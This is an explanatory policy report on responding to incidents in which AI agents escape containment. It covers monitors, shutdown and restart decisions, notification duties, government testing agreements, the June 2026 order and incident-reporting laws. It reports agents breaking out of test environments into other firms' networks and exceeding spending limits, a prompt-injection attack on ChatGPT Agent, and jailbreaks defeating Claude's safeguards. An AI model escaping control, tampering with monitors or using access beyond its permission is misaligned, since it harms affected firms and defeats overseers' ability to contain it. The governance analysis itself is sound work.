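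This warning helps explain why the agencies have a separate practice for monitors. A monitor might miss the same things the agent's developers missed. A company can check for this by staging a forbidden action and seeing whether the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor might also stop working without anybody noticing, or run on a system the agent can alter. The company can reduce the risk of tampering by keeping the monitor and its records out of the agent's reach. Johnson reports that, according to cybersecurity experts, the environments companies used during the summer lacked both adequate technical controls and outside monitoring tools.

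After the alarm, the company has to preserve evidence and stop the agent, and these goals can conflict. Engineers may want to watch for a few more minutes to learn what the agent is doing, but if it is inside another firm's network, that firm would surely prefer them to stop it at once. If the company has followed the advice to run agents on disposable machines, deleting the machine may also delete the evidence. Copying records to a separate system while the agent works would largely prevent this.

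The agencies want companies to have mechanisms that can quickly block, contain or terminate an agent, and "shut down policies" that govern when to take a model or test offline. Saul (2026), who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to security incidents, recommends four preparations that would make such a policy more useful:

- List the identities that software uses, such as service accounts and access keys.
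- Map where data enters and leaves the AI system.
- Write down how the system fails, and how a compromise could look like normal behaviour.
- Draw one decision tree for containment, showing what staff can isolate without breaking the company's live services and what it would cost to do nothing.

The list of identities is particularly relevant to agents because an agent may have used a key to start another program, which will keep running after engineers have stopped the agent. Someone who knows which keys the agent held can cancel them all.

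Saul argues that the teams that respond well did the boring work beforehand and are no faster than others. This claim is based on one practitioner's experience rather than measurement, but it fits CISA's experience after its own leak.

### Who decides to restart

Before agents resume work, the company should verify and strengthen their containment. Engineers will usually want to find the gap the agent used, close it, and retest the controls. They also have to check whether other tests have the same gap, because fixing one sandbox won't fix others if teams copied the same faulty settings.

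According to Johnson, the agencies want senior executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to make them only after hearing about the relevant risks. This makes sense because a long pause may delay a product and leave expensive computers idle, and the engineer who found the problem is in a weak position to insist on it. An executive can accept the delay on the company's behalf. If the company restarts too early and the agent escapes again, there is also a named person who approved the restart knowing the risk.

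Executive involvement could do harm if it slowed an emergency shutdown, because an agent can do a great deal in the half hour it takes to reach a vice-president. A sensible arrangement would let software or the engineer on duty stop an agent immediately, but require an executive's approval to restart it. This would fit the agencies' advice on automatic enforcement and rapid termination. The executive could still decide whether to pause more widely, for example by suspending similar tests elsewhere in the company.

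### Telling victims, government and the public

The last three practices involve people outside the company. The agencies say companies should apply all ten practices throughout an incident, so a company need not finish its repairs before contacting outsiders.

Affected parties need information most urgently. If an agent has entered a hosting firm's servers, the firm needs to know when the agent arrived, which accounts it used and whether it has stopped. Even an incomplete answer can help the firm lock those accounts straight away. The developer may also need the firm's records to work out what its agent did, which is presumably why the agencies speak of coordinating with affected parties rather than only informing them.

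Practice 9 is "Notify Government". NSA's announcement does not include an office to contact, a deadline or a list of what to report, and neither do the accounts by Hale and Johnson. A developer could reasonably notify more than one of CAISI, CISA and the FBI, and it should have contact names and phone numbers ready before its next large test.

The timing of notification is more contentious. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before it finished investigating. A company could avoid this delay by sending a short early notice that states what the agent appears to have done, which outside systems it reached, whether it has stopped,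 and who at the company can answer questions. The company could send its analysis of the cause later.

Public disclosure lets other developers check their own systems and lets outsiders judge how a company behaved. Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after a newspaper asked for comment. A company can have legitimate reasons to wait, since a detailed account of an open security gap could help someone else use it, and a victim may want time to repair its systems. The company can usually address both concerns by publishing a short statement early and the technical details after the repairs.

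### The May workshop and the industry's view

The government had started work on AI incident response before the summer's escapes. In July 2025, *America's AI Action Plan* asked NIST, including CAISI, to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in incident response standards and frameworks. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented NIST's early plans at its workshop on 14 May 2026, and proposed separate workstreams for attacks on AI systems and for misuse and malfunction.

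NIST wanted the workshop to collect existing playbooks, discuss definitions and find gaps in current guidance. One gap was in companies' own planning. Saul writes in the abstract for Amazon's talk that organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they are updating their incident response plans to cover them (NIST, 2026).

In its talk, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body whose members include several of the largest AI developers, distinguished three activities that people often confuse. The table is based on FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

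| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Keeping authorities aware of what is happening | Containing the incident and repairing the damage |
| When | Continuously | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as somebody identifies the incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | Usually from company to authority | Between all participants |
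| Who | Industry, researchers and government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

The distinction is useful because the same facts may call for different treatment. Suppose a developer discovers that a certain kind of task makes its agents ignore spending limits. It might share a description of the task with rivals so they can check their own agents. If an agent has already spent a customer's money, the developer may also have to file a report, and its engineers have to stop the payments. Rivals don't need to know the customer's name to check their agents.

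FMF itself handles only information sharing and takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. It was founded partly to set up secure channels for that sharing. Its members exchange information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate those models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking. An agent's escape might reveal such a weakness or capability, but the victim and the government would still need to hear about the escape from the developer.

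FMF also warned against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a duty to report. If a company's message to a competitor could start a legal deadline, its lawyers would want to read every message first, and engineers would share less. The concern is reasonable, though companies also benefit from rules that keep their reporting duties narrow.

Its advice to avoid deadlines that are too short for thorough analysis is less convincing on its own. Early reports do contain mistakes, and officials who act on them may do harm. But OpenAI apologized to Australia for not reporting soon enough, and requiring only a short early notice would still leave engineers time to investigate.

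FMF also warns that requiring reports does not create the ability to respond to them, which applies to governments as much as to companies. An agency may receive a perfect report within the hour and have nobody available who understands it. FMF recommends defining reporting duties precisely, building response capacity carefully and using the strengths of existing institutions.

NIST published its report on the workshop on 2 November, about two weeks after the ten practices came out. It plans to update its general guidelines on cybersecurity incident response and explore new resources to help model developers prepare. It also plans to work on monitoring, evidence collection and the sharing of incident information.

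### Differences from the 2025 playbook

Both documents could apply to the same incident. If an agent escaped and broke into another firm, the October practices would help the developer stop the agent and contact the affected firm, while the playbook's checklist would help that firm describe the attack to CISA.

| | 2025 playbook | October 2026 practices |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Attacks on AI systems | Agents that exceed their limits without an attacker |
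| Main users | JCDC members, and other companies that develop, supply or use AI | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents |
| Work before an incident | Mostly agreeing how to share information | Technical controls, scoring, drills and incoming reports |
| People to tell | Mainly CISA and its partners | Affected parties, government and the public |
| Government's part | CISA checks the report, adds information and may warn others | The ten practices are all tasks for companies |

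The October practices affect a company's daily work more than the playbook does. A developer could follow the playbook by training a few people to send good reports, but to follow the October practices it may have to rebuild its test environments and change who can approve a restart.

The guidance is voluntary, and according to Fischer and Presta, no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such escapes. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised controls and audits in a White House accord in September, so they may adopt many of the practices anyway. Their customers and insurers could also start to ask for these practices. A developer that wants to save money can still ignore the guidance, even though its tests may be the ones that most need it.

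The agencies have also said less about their own role than CISA did in the playbook. Unlike the playbook, the October list has no stage in which officials assess a control incident, choose a lead agency or send help, and NSA's announcement does not describe one. A developer deciding whether to call in the middle of the night would want to know whether anyone will answer and whether that person can help stop an agent that has already reached someone else's network.

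## Testing agreements as a line between developers and government

Some developers already know government staff who could help them in an emergency, because those staff have tested their models. Under a pre-deployment testing agreement, a developer voluntarily lets a government body examine a model before its release. Governments mainly want to find out whether the model could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. The tests also give both sides practice in exchanging secret information, which they would have to do quickly in a crisis.

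### How a test works

The developer starts by giving the testers access to the model. They can usually test it by sending prompts while it runs on the developer's computers, so the developer keeps control of the weights. According to NIST, developers also often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses to write an attack program, testers can't easily tell whether it could write one, and a criminal may find a way around the refusal.

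Evaluators from elsewhere in government may take part in testing at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. They also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. Their expertise matters because a computer scientist can't easily judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen would work. The agreements also allow tests to be run on classified systems, which evaluators may need if the test questions themselves would reveal secrets.

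In a cyber test, evaluators might give the model a practice network with hidden weaknesses, count how many it can exploit, and compare the result with those of older models. If the new model did much better, officials would know that attackers may soon have the same ability, and the developer would know to strengthen its safeguards before release.

A developer may not want to reveal how its model works, and the government may not want to reveal its test questions. In March 2026, CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

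CAISI sends its findings to the developer, which decides what to change. OpenAI described an example in September 2025. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that could browse websites and use a computer for its user, and kept testing it after release. Its testers found two security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a prompt injection could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

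This is probably the best public evidence that a testing agreement can serve as a channel for urgent news. The testers knew the product and whom to tell, and the company acted quickly. But the testers were reporting a flaw they had found themselves during planned work. In a control incident, the company would usually have to tell the government, and someone might already be suffering harm.

Outsiders now have less chance to judge CAISI's work. In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. A developer can still receive CAISI's findings privately, but a hospital or bank using the same model can't read them.

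### From two agreements to five

In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

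The agreements continued after the change of administration in 2025. By 5 May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had renegotiated the two earlier ones to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. Those priorities came from the commerce secretary's directions and from *America's AI Action Plan*, which put more weight on national security and competition with other countries. NIST says the agreements support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition".

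CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, a respectable number for a small centre. They show that developers kept cooperating when they could have stopped. The total doesn't show how deep the tests were, how many models they covered or how often they led a developer to change a product.

The texts of these agreements are not public. NIST's announcements describe their purpose and some of their terms, but an outsider can't check how long testers get, how CAISI must protect a model, or what happens if a company and CAISI disagree about a result. An outsider also can't rule out a private clause on incidents, though neither side has publicly described one.

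### Britain's institute and joint tests

UK AISI also depends on developers' consent. The British government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025) and OpenAI (July 2025), so the public can read more about the relationship than it can in the United States. But the memoranda describe cooperation in broad terms and omit most of what an engineer would need in an emergency, such as whom to call and how soon.

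The American and British governments agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together. Their institutes published joint evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. Each institute ran its own tests and shared its findings with the developer before the model's release. Both evaluations covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development. The testers also tried to get past Claude's safeguards, and the American team found that publicly known techniques defeated the built-in ones in most cases.

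A joint test would help in a later incident because both governments would have staff who know the model and each other. If the first victim of an American developer's agent were a British hospital, the developer could tell UK AISI, which could explain the model's abilities to the National Cyber Security Centre while CAISI did the same in Washington. Neither government has published a procedure for this.

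It's also unclear whether new American rules will allow joint tests. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework the White House completed in August 2026 prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If British testers had to wait until the American review ended, they would have less time to learn about a model before its release.

### The June 2026 order

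President Trump signed the order behind that framework on 2 June 2026. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the full text. Officials had 60 days to do two things:

- Create a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and set the score at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
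- Design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model to the trusted partners. Many summaries describe them as a period before public release, but the public could wait longer. The partners are supposed to use their early access to improve security, especially for critical infrastructure. For example, an electricity company could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in its control systems before criminals have the same tool.

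The order also made CAISI less central. It put the Treasury, NSA and CISA in charge of designing the framework and required them to consult the commerce secretary through NIST's director, so CAISI is no longer clearly the office that decides what a test result means. CAISI may well still do much of the testing, since Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way.

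A separate part of the order created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. It coordinates the search for flaws, checks them and helps decide which ones companies should fix first. This could help when an AI model finds thousands of flaws in a week and software makers can't fix them all at once. According to the *Complaint* (2026) from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for records about both programs, the White House did not disclose the participating companies or their terms. A senior official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the 2015 sharing law expired.

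| | CAISI agreements | June order's framework | GOLD EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | August 2024 | August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Government side | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | NSA decides which models qualify; officials from several offices review them | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the National Cyber Director |
| What companies provide | Models before and after release, often with fewer safeguards | Covered models, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | Information about software flaws |
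| What the public can read | Announcements | The order and press reports, but not the framework | The order and a short press release |

### What outsiders know about the framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was finished but wouldn't describe its contents. Although the contents were unclassified, the official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials briefed a group of companies, which agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

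People who attended or heard about the meetings have described some of the terms. A covered model is closed, meaning its developer keeps the weights private. It also has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, though the framework does not clearly define either criterion, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access in detail. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

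The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Review before release might matter more for these models, because developers can't recall them afterwards. But many small companies and researchers publish open models, and a review designed for a few large developers could be a heavy burden on them. The administration was already considering extending the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

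Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials planned to share the framework's details only with participating companies, leaving other developers and American allies to guess what it contains. The program is voluntary, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* describes a worry in the industry that firms outside the briefing won't volunteer for a review they know so little about. The White House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

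Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement about the request in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents. On 30 October, the government told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), they include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

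One of the exemptions the government claimed for that document covers classified information. That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless part of the document concerns the classified benchmark. The government has good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, but this doesn't explain why it can't publish a procedure, a contact office or a description of what companies have agreed to do.

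### Is this licensing in practice?

The order expressly bars using its section on frontier models to require a licence or any other permission to release such a model. The White House also denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying such overreach would chill free speech and innovation, according to King & Spalding's *White House issues executive order on AI innovation and security*. The argument that a licensing system exists anyway rests mainly on what officials did in the following weeks.

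On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

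*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case for calling this licensing. In it, Adam Conner argues that after Anthropic's experience, every developer would understand what might happen if it refused a request. The government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. Conner also warns that an administration could use secret decisions to reward friends, such as by approving one company's model and holding back a competitor's.

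The Center for American Progress often criticizes the president, but people with quite different politics reached a similar view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order set up involuntary preapproval and that June's events confirmed it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the result could be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concludes from the request to OpenAI that the government had not singled out Anthropic alone.

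The first of the two main replies is legal. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required licenses without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so. A company that wanted to refuse would therefore have a strong legal argument. In June, however, the department used export controls, a separate power it had never before used to control access to an AI model. Winning a lawsuit over the order wouldn't necessarily protect a company from that power, and even a few weeks in court is a long time when its competitors are still releasing models.

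The other reply is that the government needs some way to measure dangerous abilities, whatever people call it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, takes the order's ban on licensing seriously but argues that the order's benchmark could support a workable mandatory system later. Conner, too, thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the president clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision.

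"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of what happened with GPT-5.6. OpenAI had the model ready, the government asked it to wait, and OpenAI launched it broadly only after the government agreed. It's harder to say whether this is now the normal procedure, because the framework is secret and a developer may have its own reasons for delaying a model. An ordinary licence would at least come with published criteria and a way to appeal. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the government's approach "almost vibes-based".

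This dispute affects incident reporting as well as product launches. CAISI and the bureau that issued the June export controls both belong to the Commerce Department. An engineer who tells a CAISI tester that a model has done something alarming may reasonably wonder whether the report will reach officials who can take the model off the market. Taking it off the market might be right if the model is dangerous. But a company that doubts officials would use the information fairly has a reason to investigate for another week before reporting.

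### Could the testers take an emergency call?

CAISI is industry's primary point of contact, so it is an obvious place for a developer to turn. The developer already works with CAISI's staff, and both sides have rules for protecting confidential information. If an agent escapes, CISA's analysts may know the network it has entered well but know almost nothing about the model. A CAISI tester who spent three weeks trying to make the same model break into computers could tell them whether it can find new software flaws or usually depends on stolen passwords, which would help them decide what to protect first.

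The TRAINS Taskforce could help this knowledge reach other agencies. Its members already work on AI and national security, so CAISI wouldn't have to look for a biologist or a nuclear specialist during an emergency. The provision for classified testing also helps, because some officials could compare the company's account with classified intelligence.

But the contact role doesn't extend to emergency response, and NIST's May announcement mentions neither incident reports nor emergency contacts. It describes the agreements as flexible enough to respond rapidly to advances in AI. That flexibility could help CAISI arrange an unscheduled test of a new model, but it doesn't give developers someone to call outside business hours.

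CAISI has not announced a round-the-clock service. A tester might answer a personal phone at night, and this could work well in a small field where people know each other. It would fail if the tester were on a plane or had changed jobs. A standing channel needs a contact address that stays the same when staff leave, and a second person who can take over.

The testers may also be unfamiliar with the model involved in an incident. Under the June framework, officials prefer to see models close to release, but a developer may use a much earlier version internally for months. The models that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 were undergoing internal testing at OpenAI. CAISI has evaluated unreleased models, so it may sometimes know the model involved, or at least a closely related one. But if the model is an experimental version, probably only the developer's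 engineers will know it well.

A developer that shares information only with CAISI might lack the 2015 sharing law's protection from lawsuits, because CAISI is outside the Department of Homeland Security. This could be true even if the developer's testing agreement keeps the conversation confidential. The developer's lawyers would probably want it to send the same information to CISA, which would also get the report to people whose job is to help victims.

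Even a perfectly informed CAISI could not order a company to shut down its agents. It can test the model, explain the danger and ask. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy made the request about GPT-5.6, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued the order to Anthropic. CAISI's advice may carry weight with these offices, but somebody has to bring it to them, and the public agreements and announcements don't say who does this or how quickly. (A developer with good contacts might simply call all of them, which could leave four offices with four versions of the story.)

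The arrangement also leaves out many developers. CAISI has announced agreements with five companies. Others may have unannounced agreements, but the framework excludes open models and probably leaves out companies with less advanced systems. A small company can still cause a serious incident if it gives an older model powerful tools and too much access. Its staff would first have to report the incident through a public form or mailbox, and the officials who read the report might never have tested the model.

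These weaknesses would be fairly easy to reduce. CAISI and the developers could add a page to each agreement with a phone number staffed at all hours, a short list of events that call for early notice, and permission to pass the report to CISA immediately. They could publish that page without revealing anything about the tests. They could also run a drill in which a developer reports a simulated escape at night and CAISI has to find the right person at CISA.

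A company with a testing agreement could still decide not to contact the government about an incident. In comments the institute published after the summer's escapes, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI argues that voluntary reports from AI companies have proved insufficient. Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting, with the ability to investigate serious cases, and a government response capability in place before the next major incident.

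## Laws that require companies to report

Some of the mandatory reporting that Arnold wants already exists. California has a law in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report incidents since August 2025. A US federal rule will cover cyber incidents at companies that run critical infrastructure, but the White House was still reviewing it in November 2026. Each law defines an incident differently. Some definitions are so narrow that if a developer's agent broke into another company, the developer would not have to report it to its own government.

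### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, in September 2025. Its reporting duty applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an event qualifies if:

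- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

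A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Deception is the only reporting trigger that doesn't depend on actual harm, so the law doesn't cover most near-misses.

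If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be the police rather than the Office of Emergency Services. An ordinary report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could write that in an hour, but it would cover much less than CISA's checklist.

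The office must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public. It may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. From 2027 it must produce an anonymised annual summary. The reporting section does not require the office to reply to the developer, warn other companies or help contain the incident. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

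The law's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold. Their reading is understandable, since stealing a password or copying a database doesn't injure anyone, and very few break-ins cost a billion dollars.

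A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had not supported until after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, as well as conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. These changes would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but they might not cover an agent that wipes a company's computers without reading anything on them.

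The legislature had only days left in its session. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order revived parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's report of the same title. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California needs to do.

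The computing threshold could also be a problem, because a developer that built an equally capable model with less computing would have no duty to report, although the law encourages it to. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, sets a much shorter deadline of 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendments brought some key definitions into line with California's but kept the shorter deadline.

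The two reporting periods also start at different points. California's starts when the developer discovers an incident. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes New York's as starting when the developer determines that one has occurred. Under New York's rule, a developer that investigates for three weeks before deciding that an incident occurred might therefore still report on time, though regulators will presumably ask why it took so long.

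Reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, to which banks and insurers already report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The amended act gives the department broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use this power to specify how much a developer must know about an incident before the reporting period begins.

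Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes in comparing the three states.

### Federal opposition to the state laws

Around the time Hochul first signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as actively opposing state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

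An executive order can't repeal a state law, however. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, and Congress was deadlocked on the subject in August 2026. New York finished its law three months after the order. Developers should plan to comply with the state laws, even though Congress might later override them.

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and would break California law if it didn't. The ten voluntary practices of October 2026 are probably too vague about reporting to qualify.

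### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

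- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

There is no minimum of 50 victims or a billion dollars, so European officials should hear about many incidents that California's would not.

The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply, and it sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A signatory must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself to outside systems, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. The first report can leave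 out the root cause. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still report without undue delay, but has to decide for itself what that means.

The AI Office can do more with a report than California's emergency office. It can request documents and evaluate the model, and the Commission can require a developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But the Act doesn't require officials to send help, and a formal demand for documents would do little to stop an agent that was still running.

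### The US rule for critical infrastructure

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, after attacks on the software maker SolarWinds and on Colonial Pipeline. Covered companies will have to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The 72 hours start once the company reasonably believes a reportable incident has occurred.

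These duties don't apply until CISA finishes the rule, and it has missed the deadline Congress set. By 6 October 2026, CISA had sent an unpublished final draft to the White House budget office (Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*). The rule was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

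CIRCIA gives CISA firmer duties than CISA's voluntary AI playbook does. Within 24 hours of receiving a report, CISA must make the information available to the other federal agencies that need it. If CISA believes a company has failed to report, it may ask for information and then issue a subpoena.

The company that suffers the incident must report it. If a developer's AI agent broke into a power company, the power company would report the incident, perhaps without knowing that an AI agent was responsible. The developer would have to report only if it were also a covered company and the incident had substantially affected its own systems.

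### The deadlines compared

| Law | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who reports what | Deadline | Who receives it, and what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services must review the report and may pass it on. Urgent reports go to any appropriate authority |
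| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers: critical safety incidents | 72 hours from determining that one occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services. The department may write rules and enforce the law |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | In force; the Code is voluntary | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk: serious incidents | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days (critical infrastructure), 5 (cybersecurity breach), 10 (death) or 15 (other serious harm) | The AI Office may request documents and evaluate the model. The Commission may restrict or recall it |
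| CIRCIA | Not yet in force; the White House had the final rule in November | Critical infrastructure companies: substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours from a ransom payment | CISA must share the report with other agencies within 24 hours |

### One incident in two countries

In a hypothetical case, a Californian developer sells an agent that finds cheaper suppliers for its customers. On Monday 1 February 2027, the agent gets into the network of a water company with plants in Ohio and Belgium, and wipes the computers that control the pumps at both. The company's engineers recognise the break-in at 9 am that day. They trace it to the developer by noon on Tuesday, and the developer confirms that its agent was responsible. Staff run the pumps by hand for a week. Repairs cost $30 million, and nobody is hurt.

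Assume that the developer has signed the EU Code and that CISA's rule has taken effect with the deadlines in the table. The water company also has duties under NIS2, the EU's directive on network security, which requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Ignoring time zones, the first reports fall due like this:

| Due | From | To | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 February, 9 am | Water company | Belgium's cybersecurity authority | NIS2 early warning |
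| Thursday 4 February, 9 am | Water company | Belgium's cybersecurity authority | NIS2 fuller notice |
| Thursday 4 February, 9 am | Water company | CISA | CIRCIA |
| Thursday 4 February, noon | Developer | EU AI Office | Code of Practice, if the disruption was serious and irreversible |
| Sunday 7 February, noon | Developer | EU AI Office | Code of Practice, if it was only a serious cybersecurity breach |
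| No report due | Developer | California | No injury, and the damage is far below $1 billion |
| Probably no report due | Developer | New York | Key definitions now resemble California's |

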